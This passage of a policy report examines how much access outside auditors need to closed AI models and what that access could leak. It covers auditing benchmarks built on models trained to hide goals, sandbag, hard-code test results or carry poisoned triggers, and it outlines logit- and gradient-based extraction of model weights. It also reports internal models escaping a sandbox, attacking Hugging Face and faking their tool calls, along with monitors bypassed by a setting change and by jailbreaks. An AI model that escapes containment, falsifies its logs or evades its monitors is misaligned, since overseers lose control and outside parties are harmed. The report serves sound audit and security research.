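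The effect of internal tools varied in the same way. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confessions, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training. Nobody knows which of these groups a misaligned commercial model would resemble.

Internal tools helped the auditing agent with some models but not others. One model argued against AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this behavior in 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with each of two text tools. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool helped. User persona sampling with a helper succeeded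 in 14 or 15 attempts because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

Some audits scored low even though the tool had found relevant information. One model, for example, cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder surfaced features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap and expect that it may narrow as agents improve. Their figures therefore measure how well one small model used each tool, and the tools might rank differently with a skilled human or a stronger agent.

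### When a text interface finds the secret first

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, gave the auditor an easier task and got a similar ranking. They trained models to use a secret (a code word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender) while denying that they knew it. Prefilling and user persona sampling revealed the secret more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings. Reading activations also helped in most settings, but less.

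One reason is that a model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it. When the auditor asked for the secret directly, it was often absent from the activations during the refusal, so the tools could not read it. An auditor with read access should therefore examine activations while the model performs a task that requires the secret.

The way researchers plant a behaviour in a test model can also favour internal tools, just as training on documents favoured text completion in the other benchmark. In an earlier draft of the study, the researchers had trained two kinds of model on the secret alone, without unrelated conversations. This left such strong traces in the activations that internal tools worked unrealistically well on the code-word models. The advantage disappeared when the researchers added ordinary chat data.

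Access to a second model can be worth more than access to activations. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, studied poisoned models, in which an attacker has slipped a few training examples into the data so that the model inserts chosen content, such as a name, whenever it does one particular task. The auditor knows neither the task nor the content. Their method has two stages:

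1. Give the poisoned model and its base model the same prompts from 141 kinds of task, and pick the three tasks on which their next-token probabilities differ most.
2. Sample answers to those tasks from both models, and look for phrases that keep recurring in the poisoned model's answers but never appear in the base model's.

The probabilities of the five most likely tokens were enough for the first stage. Comparing hidden states or attention activations did not locate the poisoned task any better. The method also requires access to the base model, which an auditor of a commercial system would have to negotiate separately.

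### Changing activations instead of reading them

Almost all of these comparisons concern read access. Goyal and colleagues found diminishing returns from giving a detector a second or third layer. They never changed an activation, so they didn't measure what write access adds.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, changed activations, and their results complicate the finding that access matters little for fairness. They built steering vectors for gender and race and applied them to models making simulated decisions about loans, trials, university places and medical questions. For each case, they deleted any explicit mention of gender or race from the prompt and removed the activation's component along the vector. They then added the vector at eleven strengths from −1 to 1. The slope of the decision against the strength measures how much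 the decision depends on gender or race.

In the loan task, changing the applicant's stated gender altered Llama-3.1-8B's rate of bad credit ratings by less than 1 percentage point. Steering gave a slope of 5 points, with higher rates for men. In the trial task, the only evidence against the defendant was a short sample of speech. These are the scores for conviction, where a positive number means more convictions for Black defendants:

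| Model | Prompts in different dialects | Prompts stating race | Steering, vector from dialect | Steering, vector from writers' identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B, a legal model | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

The two text-based tests gave very different results, and for the legal model the effects were in opposite directions. Stating a defendant's race made every model less likely to convict a Black defendant, perhaps because the models had learned to avoid obvious discrimination. The two steering vectors had effects in the same direction for every model, although for the legal model one effect was four times as large as the other.

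The steering scores aren't directly comparable with the others, because they measure a slope per unit of steering strength rather than a difference between two groups of people. A vector built from dialect may carry informality or social class as well as race. But while an auditor can find out whether a lender's decisions differ between men and women by counting them, finding out whether the model's representation of gender influences those decisions requires changing that representation.

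Auditors can still use text outputs to confirm what an intervention suggests. When Cyberey and colleagues wrote prompts with strong indirect cues of gender, the text-based measure of bias rose towards the steering result. A text-only auditor could have found the same bias with the right prompts, but the original test would have given the auditor no reason to look for such prompts.

Write access has been less useful for getting models to confess. Steering towards honesty lowered the agents' success in AuditBench because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents followed these false leads. A vector built from answers that began with a confession worked better and was among the strongest internal tools. Adding random noise to activations was largely ineffective in Cywiński and colleagues' tests. In all these cases, the researchers changed activations to try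 to make the model reveal its secret, not to test whether a particular representation causes a behaviour.

### What more queries can replace

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and developers could trade resources, using extra data or compute to make up for access the developer refuses. The idea has some support. Varied prompts helped AuditBench's agents more than any tool that read or changed activations, and estimating fairness mainly requires queries. A developer with secrets to protect can also grant extra data or compute more easily than the access it refused.

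Collecting more outputs can substitute for access to a model's internals when the outputs contain the answer and the auditor has too few of them, but not when two explanations predict the same outputs. For example, outputs alone can't show whether a model refused because it recognised a test. Anthropic's researchers were able to investigate this only by changing the model's activations.

A fixed rule for how many extra queries make up for less access would also be unreliable. With 3,000 transcripts and only the reply text, lie detection scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so full read access added 0.21 for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma. A rule calibrated on Gemma would badly underestimate what an auditor of Mistral loses without that access. A developer that offers more queries in place of access can't know beforehand whether its model is more like Mistral or Gemma, unless somebody with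 full access has already run the comparison.

The effect of extra time is harder to judge. In the sandbagging contest, the auditors received another 80 hours at the same time as permission to train the models, so the results don't show how much the extra hours alone would have helped. AuditBench gave every agent the same budget of 25,000 tokens and did not test longer investigations.

The compute required is a weak argument against read access, at least for models of this size. Recording the activations for about 20,800 lie-detection transcripts took 2.4 GPU-hours, while training all the detectors took 458. A developer could also offer much less than full access and still preserve most of the benefit on familiar lies. The detectors used activations from one late layer, averaged over the reply and compressed from several thousand numbers to 256.

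Measuring the value of write access would require a different test. Researchers would plant the same behaviour in several models through different mechanisms, then give some auditors only text, some read access, and some both read and write access, with equal time and equal numbers of queries. The auditors would have to identify the mechanism as well as the behaviour. AuditBench scores only the behaviour, so an agent that correctly guesses "flatters users" gets full marks even if it doesn't know why the model does it.

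## What each kind of access can leak

Developers restrict auditors' access partly because of what it could expose. The weights are the most valuable asset. RAND, a US research organisation, puts the cost of running a stolen model at under half a cent per thousand tokens in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. A thief could use the model without filters or monitoring, and the developer could not get it back.

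Developers also have to protect:

- their architecture and training methods, which competitors could copy
- private data, such as customers' conversations and personal details in the training data
- hazardous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, which the model's safeguards normally block
- the details of those safeguards, which would help an attacker get around them

Training methods are harder to protect than weights, because a developer can keep the weights on a few secured servers, but a training method may be simple enough to explain in a short conversation. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a competitor that learned eight months' worth of another company's improvements could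 train an equally good model with half the compute.

### Who could misuse an auditor's access

A dishonest auditor could steal these assets, and so could an intruder who breaks into the auditor's systems. With a stolen password, the intruder can use the auditor's access and read whatever the auditor has saved. Limiting what the interface returns therefore protects against both.

Some leaks are accidental. Tlaie and Farrell rate threats to remote audits on two scales from 1 to 5, one for the resources they require and one for how deliberate they are. State espionage scores 5 on both, while accidentally posting an access key online scores 1 on both. Training and passwords that expire automatically would help with a leaked key but would hardly slow down a state.

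Charnock and colleagues warn that an auditor working for competing developers could also pass knowledge between them without meaning to. For example, an auditor who had seen one developer solve a training problem might ask another why it hadn't tried the same solution. This risk depends mostly on how much the auditor learns about how a developer builds its models, so restricting downloads does little to reduce it.

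### What logits gave away

In the best-documented leak through a restricted interface, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues worked out the size of commercial models' hidden vectors from the token probabilities that public interfaces returned (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

A model computes its logits z by multiplying its final vector x, which has h numbers, by a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

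z = Wx

The model computes a logit for each token in its vocabulary from a hidden vector with far fewer entries, so the logits cannot vary freely. LLaMA 65B, for example, computes 32,000 logits from a vector of 8,192 numbers.

A tiny model shows what follows from this. Suppose the final vector has two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens. Each set of logits is then a point in three-dimensional space, with

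z = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the columns of W. Whatever the prompt, the point lies on one flat plane through the origin. Someone who collects enough points can see that they form a plane and conclude that the hidden vector has two numbers. The same reasoning works for thousands of dimensions. The collection also reveals W itself, except for an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns.

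For under $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final matrices of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and confirmed that their widths (h) were 1,024 and 2,048. They found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its whole matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had approved the work and confirmed the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers deleted the data and did not publish that width. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used the same principle and published an estimate of about 4,096 for the model's width.

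A companion post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), says the researchers had the idea in 2020 but did not realise it would work on commercial models until October 2023. They notified the affected companies that December. Google and then OpenAI changed their interfaces, making it harder to combine log probabilities with a setting that let users raise or lower chosen logits. The changes made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered that setting, so its models were not vulnerable.

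The attack exposed only a small part of each model. In LLaMA 65B, the final matrix has

8,192 × 32,000 ≈ 262 million weights

or 0.4% of the total. The researchers doubt that a direct extension could recover the rest, because the method relies on the last step being linear and the earlier layers are not.

The companies' fix would limit an auditor little, since comparing two answers requires their log probabilities but doesn't require adjusting logits. Hiding all probabilities would limit an auditor more. Finlayson and colleagues show that the same property of logits can reveal certain kinds of model update and identify which model produced an output. An auditor could use this to check whether customers are getting the audited model.

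Logits can also reveal private information in the input. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), probes using only the highest logits predicted, better than chance, many details of the input that the question had not asked about. With the top 20 logits, as few as 100 examples were enough to beat chance. This hardly matters if the auditor wrote the whole input, but could matter if the input included a secret system prompt or a customer's documents.

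### Activations and gradients

Activations reveal more than logits about both the model and its input. An auditor who can read activations at every layer can find the model's depth by counting the layers and its width by counting the values in each activation vector. In *What do your logits know?*, the most informative layer's activations revealed more about the input than the top two logits did.

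Reading activations on ordinary prompts doesn't reveal the weights. An auditor who also has write access can copy a weight matrix column by column, as in the earlier example.

Gradients carry information about the weights too. If part of the model computes y = Wx, and L is the score that the auditor differentiates, then

∂L/∂x = Wᵀ ∂L/∂y

so the weights directly shape the gradient that comes back. RAND warns that an engineer could easily extract the weights through an interface that accepts any loss function and returns the loss.

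Carlini and colleagues review earlier attempts to copy whole networks. In 2019, Milli and colleagues showed that gradients were enough to copy a simple two-layer network almost exactly. Later attacks copied deeper networks from their outputs alone, but none works on a commercial language model, partly because these models accept only tokens, while the attacks need to make tiny changes to numerical inputs. The models are also far larger, contain components that the attacks cannot handle and return outputs with limited precision.

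An interface for causal interventions lets the auditor insert any vector, which removes the first of these obstacles. The failure of such attacks on ordinary chat interfaces is therefore weak evidence that they would fail on an interface designed for auditors.

### Distillation

A competitor can distil a model from its answers alone, without access to activations or gradients. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of abusing the ordinary interface to those models.

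Fear of distillation has already made audits harder, as with Anthropic's check on edited conversations. But an auditor's ordinary transcripts add little to what a determined competitor could buy through customer accounts. Material that customers can't get poses a greater risk, such as raw reasoning, token probabilities and answers from model versions that refuse fewer requests. A developer can limit and monitor how much of this an auditor collects. A steering experiment that returns one score per run gives a competitor almost nothing to train on.

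### Exposure by operation

The table shows what each operation could expose if the developer adds no further safeguards.

| Operation | What a dishonest auditor or intruder could get | What a competitor sharing the auditor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Send text and read answers or reasoning | Material for distillation, harmful answers, ways around safeguards | Where the model is weak |
| See token probabilities | The model's width and part of its last layer | The width |
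| Read activations | Width, depth and private text in the input | Width and depth |
| Write activations | Harmful answers with safeguards weakened; with read access, the weights | Which interventions weaken safeguards |
| Differentiate | Prompts that defeat safeguards; information about the weights | Which attacks work |
| Train | Use of a version without safeguards while access lasts | How much training removes the safeguards |
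| Copy | The weights, permanently | The full architecture |
| Read documents and training data | Training methods, private data, safeguard designs | Training methods |

Hurel and colleagues made a more detailed matrix for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. They rated each type of access as a low, medium or high risk for threats such as theft and tampering. They rated write access as the riskiest, because an attacker could use it to change how the model behaves.

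However, the matrix puts temporary changes to activations in the same row as permanent changes to weights and safety controls. That row's examples of tampering include poisoning a model and planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. An auditor who steers a separate copy can't do either to the model customers use if the host restores the original after each run. The matrix also groups reading activations with reading weights and rates the two together as a high risk for theft.

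Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. But a developer who relied on the matrix could refuse a steering experiment because of dangers that fine-tuning poses, not steering.

### How much data has to leave

An audit may be able to work within the kind of limit on outgoing data that Bau proposed, depending on what the auditor needs to export.

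Consider a model with 100 layers, 12,288 values per layer for each token and 2 bytes per value. Its residual stream activations take up

12,288 × 2 × 100 ≈ 2.5 million bytes per token

or 2.5 terabytes for a million tokens. If the model has a trillion weights of one byte each, they take up 1 terabyte. An auditor who downloads all the activations for about 400,000 tokens has therefore moved as much data as someone stealing the entire model. A limit high enough to allow that download would also allow the theft.

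RAND suggests letting authorised users run any code they like on a secure server that limits total output, for example to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. As an example of a limit for one server, RAND gives 400 kilobytes per hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes per year. Different results from the example model would take very different times to download at that rate:

| What leaves the server | Size | Time at 400 KB per hour |
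|---|---|---|
| An average-difference vector for one layer | 25 KB | 4 minutes |
| One 4-byte logit difference from each of 80,000 runs | 320 KB | 48 minutes |
| An average-difference vector for every layer | 2.5 MB | 6 hours |
| One layer's activations at one token in each of 10,000 prompts | 246 MB | 26 days |
| All the weights | 1 TB | 285 years |
| All the activations for a million tokens | 2.5 TB | 700 years |

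The 80,000 runs could be 10,000 prompts, each run under eight settings that include several control vectors. An auditor could build a vector, test it thoroughly and download the results in a day.

Under this limit, downloading full transcripts of the 19,200 investigations in the earlier steering example would take 100 days if each were 50 kilobytes. The auditor could instead have another model grade the transcripts on the server, then download the scores and a sample of the transcripts to check.

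Individual allowances need a shared limit as well. RAND also suggests giving approved researchers 1 gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts at most. One account would need 83 years to remove a terabyte, but an intruder who controlled all 50 would need only

1,000 GB / (50 × 1 GB per month) = 20 months

RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size of a model is at most a tenth of its actual size, because thieves could store the weights less precisely or take only part of the model. On that assumption, the intruder would need two months.

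Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought output limits were extremely useful and compatible with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The concern about disruption is more convincing for a developer's own engineers, who move large files every day, than for an auditor measuring the effect of an intervention. The experts agreed much more about the value of secure enclaves, although in 2024 RAND considered these not yet ready for production use.

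### Interfaces for people who work with the weights

The third of RAND's five security levels aims to stop criminal groups and dishonest employees. It includes the output limit and allows nobody to read the weights directly. RAND also suggests two alternatives to the server with limited output.

One way to limit leaks is to offer only functions that the security team has checked and considers hard to abuse. In RAND's example for training, users can insert vectors at the model's input and read results from its last layer. That interface would not support patching in the middle of the model. A steering interface could still qualify, but the security team would have to check it specifically.

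The other option is a computer with no outside connections, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. Users can run whatever they want, including patches and searches for circuits. This is expensive and hard to provide for many people, but it might suit a short audit that needs a lot of access.

RAND notes that popular interpretability software meets none of these standards because it gives users full access to the weights. A developer therefore can't give an auditor secure access just by installing the usual tools.

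RAND also allows at most 100 people to use the server with limited output, 50 to use the isolated computer and 20 to make copies. An audit team would count toward these limits. At this level, no third-party service may have access to the weights, which seems to rule out giving an auditor a copy.

### What output limits cannot protect

An output limit does little to protect small secrets. A model's width is a single number, and 400 kilobytes is enough for a long description of how a developer trains its models. The limit also doesn't stop someone from using a model with weakened safeguards to plan a cyberattack, since the answer may be only a page long.

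Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge so that few people know a whole method. In an audit, one person could study the model's activations while another reads the training documents. But this makes it harder to connect the two. In the hidden-objective contest, each of the three successful teams had both the training data and the weights. A less disruptive precaution is to bar anyone who has seen one developer's training methods from auditing a competitor until an agreed period has passed.

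To reduce the risk from dishonest auditors and intruders, Hurel and colleagues recommend screening the auditor's staff and checking the auditor's security before granting access. They also recommend logging sessions and making accounts expire. An auditor who finds a dangerous ability would have to tell the developer within an agreed number of hours, and the contract would protect research done in good faith.

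Some of these safeguards would make the audit less reliable. The developer can learn what the auditor tested from session logs. Hurel and colleagues also want contracts to require that data be destroyed, which could prevent anyone from checking a disputed result later. The parties could instead seal the data and leave it with someone they both trust.

Tlaie and Farrell suggest adding statistical noise to results so that nobody can work out personal details from them. That suits an average over many customers' conversations. In a steering experiment with a modest effect, though, the noise could hide the effect. They also recommend confidentiality agreements with clear penalties, but insist that these must not weaken protection for whistleblowers. (Contracts may also let the developer remove secrets from the published report.)

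### How strong are the developers' objections?

The case against giving auditors a copy of the weights is strong. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model without restricting access to its files, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

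Other known incidents are less relevant to audits. Hurel and colleagues describe an Anthropic contractor that left a folder open to the public containing guidance on which websites to use when fine-tuning Anthropic's models. *Business Insider*, which reported this in July 2025, found no evidence that anyone had misused the material. Hurel and colleagues also mention thieves who stole access tokens from a sales chatbot company and used them to take its customers' data. An auditor's stolen passwords could cause similar damage.

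None of the incidents Hurel and colleagues describe involves an auditor working through a restricted interface. This is only weak evidence that such interfaces are safe, because few auditors have had deep access to closed models and companies disclose little about security incidents.

Charnock and colleagues think leaks through auditors are unlikely, and say other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, staff screening, escorts and rooms where auditors read documents on site. Tlaie and Farrell say that auditors of very large online platforms in the EU can already see source code, and that reviews of high-risk medical devices often cover algorithms and training data.

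The comparison is convincing for documents and for experiments on the developer's servers, where the main dangers are familiar ones such as dishonest staff and stolen passwords. It is weaker for copies of the weights, because leaked weights give the thief a working copy of the product, while a leaked audit file may embarrass a bank but doesn't let a stranger run it.

Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the risks, since developers often invite outside audits that no law requires. But most of those audits gave the auditor little access, so they show only that developers find narrow access worthwhile.

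A more ordinary objection is that supporting auditors takes staff time. Someone has to check the auditor's code, watch the logs and answer questions, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard procedures and a single contact person to reduce the work. A developer that already applies RAND's limits to its own researchers would have much of the system in place and could give auditors accounts on it.

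## The access that agreements and laws now provide

Outside auditors of closed models have mostly worked through an interface, on terms the developer set for each model. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, for example, it had the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire. This access was enough for experiments on prompts, but METR's list of what it received doesn't include activations. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication.

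In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outside auditors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. The agreements that followed cover documents, staff and reports in some detail but are much less clear about what the auditors may do to a model.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce as assessors. Depending on the evaluation, they may receive model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, and may talk with staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement.

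For causal interventions, "model checkpoints" is the ambiguous item, because access to a checkpoint could mean being able to load it on a machine and run any code on it, or only being able to send it prompts. Only the first kind of access lets an auditor read and write activations, compute gradients and train the model.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for subversion, meaning a model undermining its own or its successors' alignment or control. OpenAI wants them to assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage they get selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints and data, records of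 flagged behaviour, and "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing". Those tools could include steering or fine-tuning, but neither appears in the terms Mowshowitz quotes. Access to them matters most for the claim about strong tests, because a model that recognised the tests without saying so would also pass them.

METR's terms are narrower on this point. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. It gets monitoring records and transcripts from training and evaluation, and it may send prompts to relevant checkpoints and sample their outputs. The terms also mention "elicitation experiments", which in other audits have included fine-tuning, but the list of access doesn't include training or activations. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would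 cover OpenAI's monitors.

The fullest published terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It describes a six-week on-site review, starting in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased OpenAI model, and read the raw chain of thought, selected evaluations, many past transcripts and OpenAI's written safety arguments. They may bring some of their own tools. Transluce does not say whether those tools may read or change activations, and does not mention training. It can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

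Goodfire is the only one of the four with an explicit mandate to work on model internals. Its interpretability researchers will use the company's own platform to help monitor and debug training runs. That almost certainly involves reading activations. OpenAI's description doesn't make clear whether it also involves changing them, although steering and patching are standard tools in the field. Even if Goodfire can do both, this would not be an external audit in the usual sense, because OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience for the findings, which they will use to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

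### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic announced its first large arrangement on September 18 in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will lead the work, which includes testing and attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

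Anthropic says that embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, observe models during training and be able to speak directly to staff. It adds that many details are still undecided and that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. The announcement therefore leaves both questions about operations open. Some Anthropic employees steer Claude with vectors they choose, as they did for the company's system cards, but most employees presumably cannot.

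| Arrangement | People, time and money | Access to models | Changing activations or training the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | six people, four months | selected released and unreleased models, and checkpoints | not stated |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | not stated | analysis of model internals | not stated |
| METR at OpenAI | not stated | sampling from checkpoints of one training run | not stated; "sampling" suggests neither |
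| Transluce at OpenAI | six weeks; OpenAI pays for compute, devices and workspace | a handful of models, with raw chain of thought | not stated |
| Accenture at Anthropic | at least $1 billion from each company over five years | comparable to an employee's | not stated |

A developer may still let an auditor steer the model under any of these agreements. But if the auditor reports no sign of hidden test recognition, outside readers will need to know whether the auditor could have suppressed that recognition, and they can't learn this from the agreements' terms.

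### An investigation without the model

An earlier visit to OpenAI shows how much an auditor can learn on site without interacting with the model. In the summer of 2026, internal OpenAI models escaped the sandbox where the company was testing them and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated during the six-day visit that Goyal and colleagues describe, in which three researchers worked on seven agreed questions.

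Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe the limits they worked under. The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, far too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. OpenAI had planned for only two days on site.

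The investigators estimated that the transcripts were also missing about 10% of the agents' activity. The agents had learned to fake their tool calls, so the recorded commands no longer matched what the agents did. Such techniques affected roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

With better records, the investigators could have described what happened more completely, but they still could not have tested why it happened. To test whether the agents attacked Hugging Face because they took it for part of the exercise, for example, someone would have to restore the agents to a point before the attack, change what they had read about the target and run them again. This is a prompt experiment, the least demanding kind of intervention in this report, but the investigators could not run it even while working in the developer's own offices.

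In METR's first embedded exercise, at Anthropic in March 2026, one researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. This was about 15 working days, compared with 18 for the three investigators at OpenAI, but the METR researcher could act on the live system. Changing one setting made an agent's traffic appear to come from outside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the monitoring did not cover such traffic. This change was in effect a causal intervention on the oversight system. The exercise also showed that the monitors missed all calls to subagents and that simple jailbreaks reliably got past them.

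The two exercises had different purposes, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about which team did better. Apollo Research draws a different lesson from the Hugging Face incident, which is that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. That is a good argument for having auditors inside the company during training, but it leaves open what they should be able to do there.

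### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers access in more detail than the American laws do. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give external evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and enough time. The Code does not list the operations that this access includes, so Charnock and colleagues, in their earlier paper on access levels, infer them from several provisions.

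Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, evaluation teams should receive the model specification (a document on how the model should behave), the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results, where appropriate to the risk and method. For most risks and methods, at least 20 business days is appropriate for the evaluation. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators conduct evaluations under the same appendix, so these evaluators can appeal to the same rules as the developer's own team.

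Another provision, Measure 3.5 on monitoring after release, entitles external evaluators to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations and to those versions' chains of thought. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need the same access before release, since the security risks and costs are likely similar. The inference is sensible, but a developer could dispute it.

Under the Code, access can be "appropriate" by meeting current best practice, by meeting the state of the art or by using more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each:

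| Level | Standard in the Code | What the level adds for the auditor | Interventions it allows | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | best practice | text, chain of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | changes to prompts | at least 20 business days |
| AL2 | state of the art | log probabilities, sampling settings, fine-tuning on the auditor's data, responses of safety filters | also training | at least 20 business days |
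| AL3 | more innovative | activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with the auditor's own loss | also patching, steering and gradient methods | more than 20 business days |

The paper's list for AL2 leaves out activations, which first appear at AL3, even though the paper calls AL2 grey-box access and elsewhere classes observing activations as grey-box. An auditor promised AL2 could therefore fine-tune a model without being able to run even a simple probe on it.

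The mapping is the researchers' own interpretation, and they say the Code can be read in other ways. They also note that following best practice, or even the state of the art, does not necessarily satisfy the Code. Still, if their reading is right, signatories have no general duty to let outsiders change activations, though they may do so as an innovative extra.

This is somewhat circular, because best practice means what developers already accept. A kind of access that no developer grants cannot become best practice. In January 2026 the researchers wrote that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. If Goodfire is patching or steering OpenAI's models, a regulator could cite that as a precedent, although OpenAI could answer that Goodfire is helping its researchers, not evaluating the model for anyone else.

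The time given to external evaluators has varied widely. Those testing Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. METR later had 10 business days for Claude Mythos 5.1, half the Code's figure of 20. Apollo Research had four months at OpenAI, well over that figure, and Transluce had six weeks, or 30 business days before subtracting Christmas and New Year. Twenty business days may be enough for an auditor with working tools and a familiar model, but it is tight for one who has to build vectors, find the right layers, run controls and then repeat the tests.

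### American laws and bills

US state laws mainly regulate what developers publish. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess those risks and its mitigations. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. A company can meet these requirements without giving auditors any access, provided it reports accurately.

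New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach, requiring developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents. It gives outside auditors no right to examine a model's internals.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further. Large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's requirements for safety frameworks, according to Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments. Because this is a compliance audit, an auditor could do much of the work from documents and interviews, as a financial auditor does, without running the model.

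In Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a proposal, so an auditor cannot rely on it for access.

An auditor who wants to steer or patch a closed model therefore needs the developer's permission. The Code and the state laws can help the auditor negotiate, because a developer that must describe its use of outside evaluators has some reason to make the description look good.

### Parity with which employee?

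Researchers who find these arrangements too weak usually ask for access parity. Under parity, an auditor can steer a model to test its alignment if the developer's own staff can, so nobody has to list the permitted operations in advance. But what "employee-like access" includes depends on the employee, since many people at a large AI company never work with a model's activations.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for auditors to have the same access to relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' data. It also calls for auditors to be able to speak candidly and one to one with relevant staff.

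The letter sets four other conditions:

- Auditors should be independent, with full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings.
- Developers should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
- Auditors should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and have unfiltered contact with the company's board.
- Developers should not retaliate against auditors for unflattering conclusions, and auditors' funding should survive such conclusions.

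Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, also favour parity. They would give auditors the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers, which at Anthropic would almost certainly include steering. They add that a developer should grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the auditor that reason.

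Their paper organises the subject around seven design questions. Transluce's pilot, which has the most complete public terms, falls short of their recommendations on most of them:

| Design question | What GovAI's researchers recommend | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| What can auditors examine? | monitoring of internal agents, security controls on those agents, and model alignment | OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training |
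| How do they gather information? | infrastructure, staff and documents, with parity | a handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents |
| How long does it last? | continuously | six weeks |
| When does it happen? | all the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | once, with a broader follow-up intended for early 2027 |
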